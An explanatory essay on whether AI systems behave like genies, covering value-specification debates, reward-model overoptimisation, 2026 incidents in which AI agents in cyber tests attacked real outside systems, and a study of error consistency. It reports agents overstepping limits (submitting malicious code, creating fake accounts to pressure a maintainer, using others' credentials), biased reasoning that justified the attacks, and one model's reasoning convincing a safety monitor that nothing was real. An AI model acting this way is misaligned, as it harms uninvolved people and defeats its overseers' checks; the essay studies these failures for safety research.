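Any limit on how hard an AI system optimises has drawbacks, so it matters whether real systems behave like genies. The genie stories suggest that a system may understand a wish and still grant it in a ruinous way. They also suggest that a strong system with the wrong target should keep failing in the same direction, because it steers towards whatever scores highest. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now provide evidence on both ideas.

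### Knowing what the wisher meant

In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. He reasoned that the machine couldn't have misunderstood him or been too weak, since then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It probably didn't hate him either, because someone would have had to build it that way. He thought people overlooked the possibility that it knew exactly what he meant and had no reason to act on it.

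Bensinger was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI that took "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about so much else that it could never become powerful. Bensinger replied that an AI could fail this way without being confused. Programmers choose a system's goals while it is still weak and while they don't fully understand human values. The system may later understand those values better than they do, but it will use that knowledge to pursue the goals it already has.

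Bensinger argued that programmers cannot fix the problem just by telling the system to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to work them out, because they have to build in that instruction too, along with some test of what counts as better. If the test is slightly off, the system will aim for whatever passes it. Humans show the same split between knowledge and motive. They know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but they still use contraceptives.

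Bensinger has since called some of the essay's points false or confusingly written. The essay assumed that someone would write the goals by hand, as code, whereas developers of language models train a network on an enormous amount of text and then adjust its behaviour. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant.

### A judge that anyone can consult

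The researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He wasn't accusing them of expecting stupid genies, though many readers thought he was. He separated three problems:

1. *Understanding*: the AI has to know what people value.
2. *Specification*: people need a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is.
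3. *Motivation*: the AI has to pursue the outcomes that the function ranks highly.

An AI can understand human values without giving developers a function that scores outcomes by those values, because it might lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 does answer, so developers could ask a model like it for the scores. Barnett expected such scores to match an ordinary person's judgement before long. He thought MIRI had treated specifying human values as a serious obstacle, and that this obstacle was now much smaller. As evidence of MIRI's view, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares showed Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods a room when told to fill a cauldron. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail at that task. He agreed that motivating an AI to act on human values was still an unsolved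 problem.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He considers getting something into an AI's preferences a different and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. His 2024 note on the Outcome Pump essay responds to people who cited the essay as proof that he had once believed otherwise. He points out that the essay's central example isn't an AI, and that the essay is about the complexity of what a system would have to value.

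The pump understands nothing, but the essay never gives this as the reason the mother dies. That defence of the essay is fair, but it doesn't answer Barnett's strongest point, about who has to supply the complexity. Engineers who can write "ask the language model" no longer have to spell out a whole morality themselves, because the network learned much of it from text. A target built this way could also contain the millions of bits that Marklund and colleagues' theorem may require.

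A sceptic in the comments answered that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, while an AI could have a language model's judgement built into its own reasoning.

In a later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky raised the more serious difficulty that nobody can connect an abstract function to an AI. The function has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button, and a capable agent may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces a high score. Barnett thought people could keep control of the judge, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it and other AI tools can help.

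A language model that scores outcomes is a reward model, so the experiments with reward models bear on this disagreement. In those experiments, true value often rose and then fell as the optimiser found responses that the reward model overrated. Matching an ordinary person's judgement on ordinary outcomes is therefore enough for mild optimisation but may not be for a harder search. Barnett seems right that the literal-minded genie is a poor description of current assistants, but his function would be safe to maximise only if it were also roughly right about outcomes that nobody has thought to ask about.

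### How to tell whether a system cares

The argument about motivation also has a weakness, because it's unclear what would count as evidence. One commenter asked what knowledge of GPT-4's inner workings could show that it merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Another thought that current models do care about what people want, and that the dispute had always been about whether powerful ones would do so robustly. Robust caring would have to generalise to new situations, leave no room for conflicting aims, and survive a large increase in optimisation pressure, for example when the model runs unsupervised for a long time.

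A later critic suggested a practical definition. A system knows how to behave if it behaves properly when given the right incentive, and it counts as caring if it behaves properly in any situation people can in practice put it in. To compare the two, researchers can ask a model about a harmful action, then give it a task that the action would help it finish. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, in which the model refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of cancer research, included only the first step.

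### An attack that the model called harmful

An accident in the summer of 2026 provided evidence about how AI agents act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks, it gave them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving one of these tests. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

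The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm.

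In the argument's terms, the target was the flag, and the true value included leaving strangers alone. Schneier and Raghavan would call this a golem failure, because the agent pursued what its users asked for at other people's expense.

The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. By the critic's definition, Mythos 5 knew how to behave in these situations and did not care enough to do it. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

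In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, correctly, that its targets were simulated, so it may have attacked because it expected no real victims. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking so were often invalid, and it had reasoned in the same way about real people in July. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions that it may be in a simulation.

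### Three models and a misconfigured test

Anthropic had found four other incidents involving its own Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how the models broke into real outside systems during similar exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, in which the models went wrong in different ways.

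| Model | What it concluded | What made it stop or attack less |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| An internal research model | The target was on a full copy of the internet | Realising that the target was real, though most reruns kept attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target was simulated | Only unambiguous evidence that it was real |

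Opus 4.7 comes closest to an honest misunderstanding. It mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, partly because the names matched. It attacked far less often when researchers added signs that it had no permission. It was still reckless, because it hardly ever questioned its assumption. But understanding its instructions better would have removed much of the danger, as an optimist about language models would expect.

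Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the system was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. They also showed the same evidence to copies of Mythos 5 with no history of the task, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task made it less likely to do so.

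Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. In a milder example from a business simulation, the model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to join a price-fixing scheme.

Bensinger's genie has accurate beliefs and the wrong goals. Mythos 5's stated beliefs seem to have shifted to suit its goal, which makes questioning the model less useful. Its answers about possible harm were inconsistent, and it admitted more when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

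### How much weight on a stranger?

A simple model shows why it is hard to separate what an agent believes from what it cares about. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to an agent, that harming a real person costs it $L$, and that it thinks its target is real with probability $p$. It attacks as long as

$$pL<1$$

With $L = 100$, the agent stops once the chance of a real victim reaches 1%, and with $L = 1.1$, once it reaches about 91%. The Outcome Pump gives no weight to anything outside the wish, so its $L$ is 0 and it never stops.

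Mythos 5 mostly ignored hints that its target was real and stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. An agent that values strangers only slightly more than the flag would do the same. Valuing strangers so little would be a small version of what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. But an agent with $L = 100$ would also behave this way if it reasoned that $p$ was below 1% until the evidence became unambiguous.

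Some evidence supports each explanation. The fresh copies suggest that biased reasoning kept $p$ too low. But Mythos 5 sometimes responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated, which seems more like an agent with a low $L$. Anthropic also examined the network's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. An attack does the same harm under either explanation, but the difference matters to developers because a low $L$ calls for different values, while a biased $p$ calls for more honest reasoning.

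Under either explanation, Mythos 5 differs from a pure genie, because it stopped when it could no longer deny the harm. Opus 4.7 also responded to questions of permission. These systems can still be dangerous when they understand the wish, but they aren't indifferent to everything outside it.

### When no permitted solution exists

The incidents also resemble the burning building example when the nearest fire engine is an hour away. A wish is most dangerous when there is no ordinary way to fulfil it. To study the failures, Anthropic built an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

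These rates are far higher than anything in the ordinary record. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which internet access had seemed possible. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That search missed a fourth incident, but a later scan of some 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as severe. A developer who looked only at the overall frequency would have concluded that the behaviour was extremely rare, without seeing that this was because the situation itself was rare. The railway manager with her average results faced a similar problem, but here developers could expose the fault directly with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

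Unlike the Outcome Pump, an agent can give up. Some of the Claude models tried to stop their task, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort. An option to report that the task couldn't be done might have prevented that incident, but it would do little to stop an agent that prefers to keep trying.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The models didn't try to hide what they had done or work with other agents. Mythos 5 did try to obtain money and used other people's credentials, but only as steps towards the flag, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

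Anthropic found biased reasoning in the records of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as that training went on. Adding more exercises aimed at alignment made it rarer on a separate test. The company couldn't identify a single root cause.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

A wrong target leads to the same few states only if the system steers towards them consistently. A system that fails inconsistently may still do damage, but it doesn't concentrate probability on the states that rank highest on its target. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

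They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time.

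The main results use a version of this split based on KL divergence, but a version based on squared distances gave similar results. The squared version is easier to calculate by hand. For a question with four options, each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
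| Right half the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Right half the time, otherwise a random wrong option | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise a random wrong option | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |

The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Two tests were multiple-choice exams on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, agents repaired real software, and automatic checks counted how much of it then worked. The models also answered questions about AI safety. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its response changed with nearly every attempt.

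In all these tests, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models spend longer on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question by whether the model had reasoned for more or less time than usual for that question. The longer ones were clearly less consistent, even though both groups were about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget in advance, by contrast, improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

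Larger models made fewer mistakes overall. As Qwen3 grew, its remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Results like these lead the researchers to expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

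### Consistent within a run, scattered between runs

The measure has a property that matters for judging genies. In the last two rows of the table, the error-incoherence is about 90% whether or not the wrong answers agree with one another. A model that makes the same serious mistake one time in ten scores almost the same as one that makes random slips. (Over a whole exam, a model can still get a low score if it answers most questions perfectly and is reliably wrong about a few.)

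Mythos 5 attacked in 9 of 43 runs. If the only possible results are an attack or no attack, this gives an error-incoherence of 79%, which would make the behaviour mostly scatter. Yet in the worst run the model wrote malicious code, submitted it and then invented people to argue for it, all to serve a single aim. Error-incoherence measures whether repeated runs end the same way, so it can be high even when individual runs are purposeful from start to finish, and one such run may be enough for a disaster.

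This weakens the inference from the finding about longer reasoning to a future of accidents without goals. It doesn't explain the finding itself, because the researchers compared groups with similar accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues support that step with a theoretical argument. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that some rule takes each state of its text to the next. Systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a share of zero among all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect an AI to act as an optimiser unless someone works hard to make it one. This is another counting argument, with the same flaw as the ones about scheming. Companies do work hard to make agents that pursue a task to the end, because customers pay for them.

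That work also affects the balance between bias and variance. The researchers averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to the science exam and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance from 0.18 to about 0.006 and error-incoherence from 90% to 22%. An agent can't average actions that it can't undo, but the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. Methods that make an agent more reliable therefore reduce variance without correcting any wrong aim.

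The researchers describe the most important limit of these experiments themselves. They divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because the correct answer to an exam question is also the answer everyone wants. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, this gap would become the main source of error as models grow more capable and their other errors shrink. The genie picture describes this case, which these experiments didn't test. The reward-model experiments did test it, and the proxy's errors mattered more as optimisation increased.

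All the models in the study date from 2025. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents worked on a single task for 10 hours or more, so newer agents can stay on course for that long in at least some cases.

### Ability and the rate of failure

Anthropic's results show that ability alone doesn't determine how models fail or how often. If it did, models of similar strength would fail in similar ways, and each new generation would fail more often. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it checked whether its surroundings were real and admitted its biased reasoning when researchers questioned it. In the exercise with no permitted solution, the newer Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. Differences in training presumably account for much of the remaining variation.

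A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't mean that an agent's target is safe, however. An agent that misbehaved in one run in a thousand would still do so about 1,000 times in a million runs. Any measured rate also depends on the scenarios the testers choose.

### Much stronger systems

The reward-model experiments increased the optimisation while keeping the target fixed, but the evidence on agents comes mostly from comparing different models, whose training changed both their abilities and their aims. The fall from 80% to 30% could mean that the newer Claude models have better aims, or that their remaining faults show up only in rarer situations. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show whether they would attack a real system more or less often.

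The agents had no goals beyond their tasks, which is reassuring, but a capture-the-flag exercise offers almost nothing to an agent that wants lasting control over people. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the pull towards power is strongest for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and none of these agents had that chance. The tests so far may therefore be unable to distinguish an agent that would take such a chance from one that never would.

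The findings on scatter are also hard to project forward. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, but a question that is hard for a model with 32 billion parameters may be easy for its successors. If the pattern holds, each new generation will fail more consistently on tasks that used to be hard, and the scatter will move to harder tasks. Nobody knows whether a plan to take control would be easy enough for future models to pursue consistently.

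People could also recognise these failures once they looked, because a break-in at a stranger's company is plainly wrong. A much stronger system might produce plans that its overseers can't judge, and they may have to rely on the system's own explanation or another AI's assessment. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.
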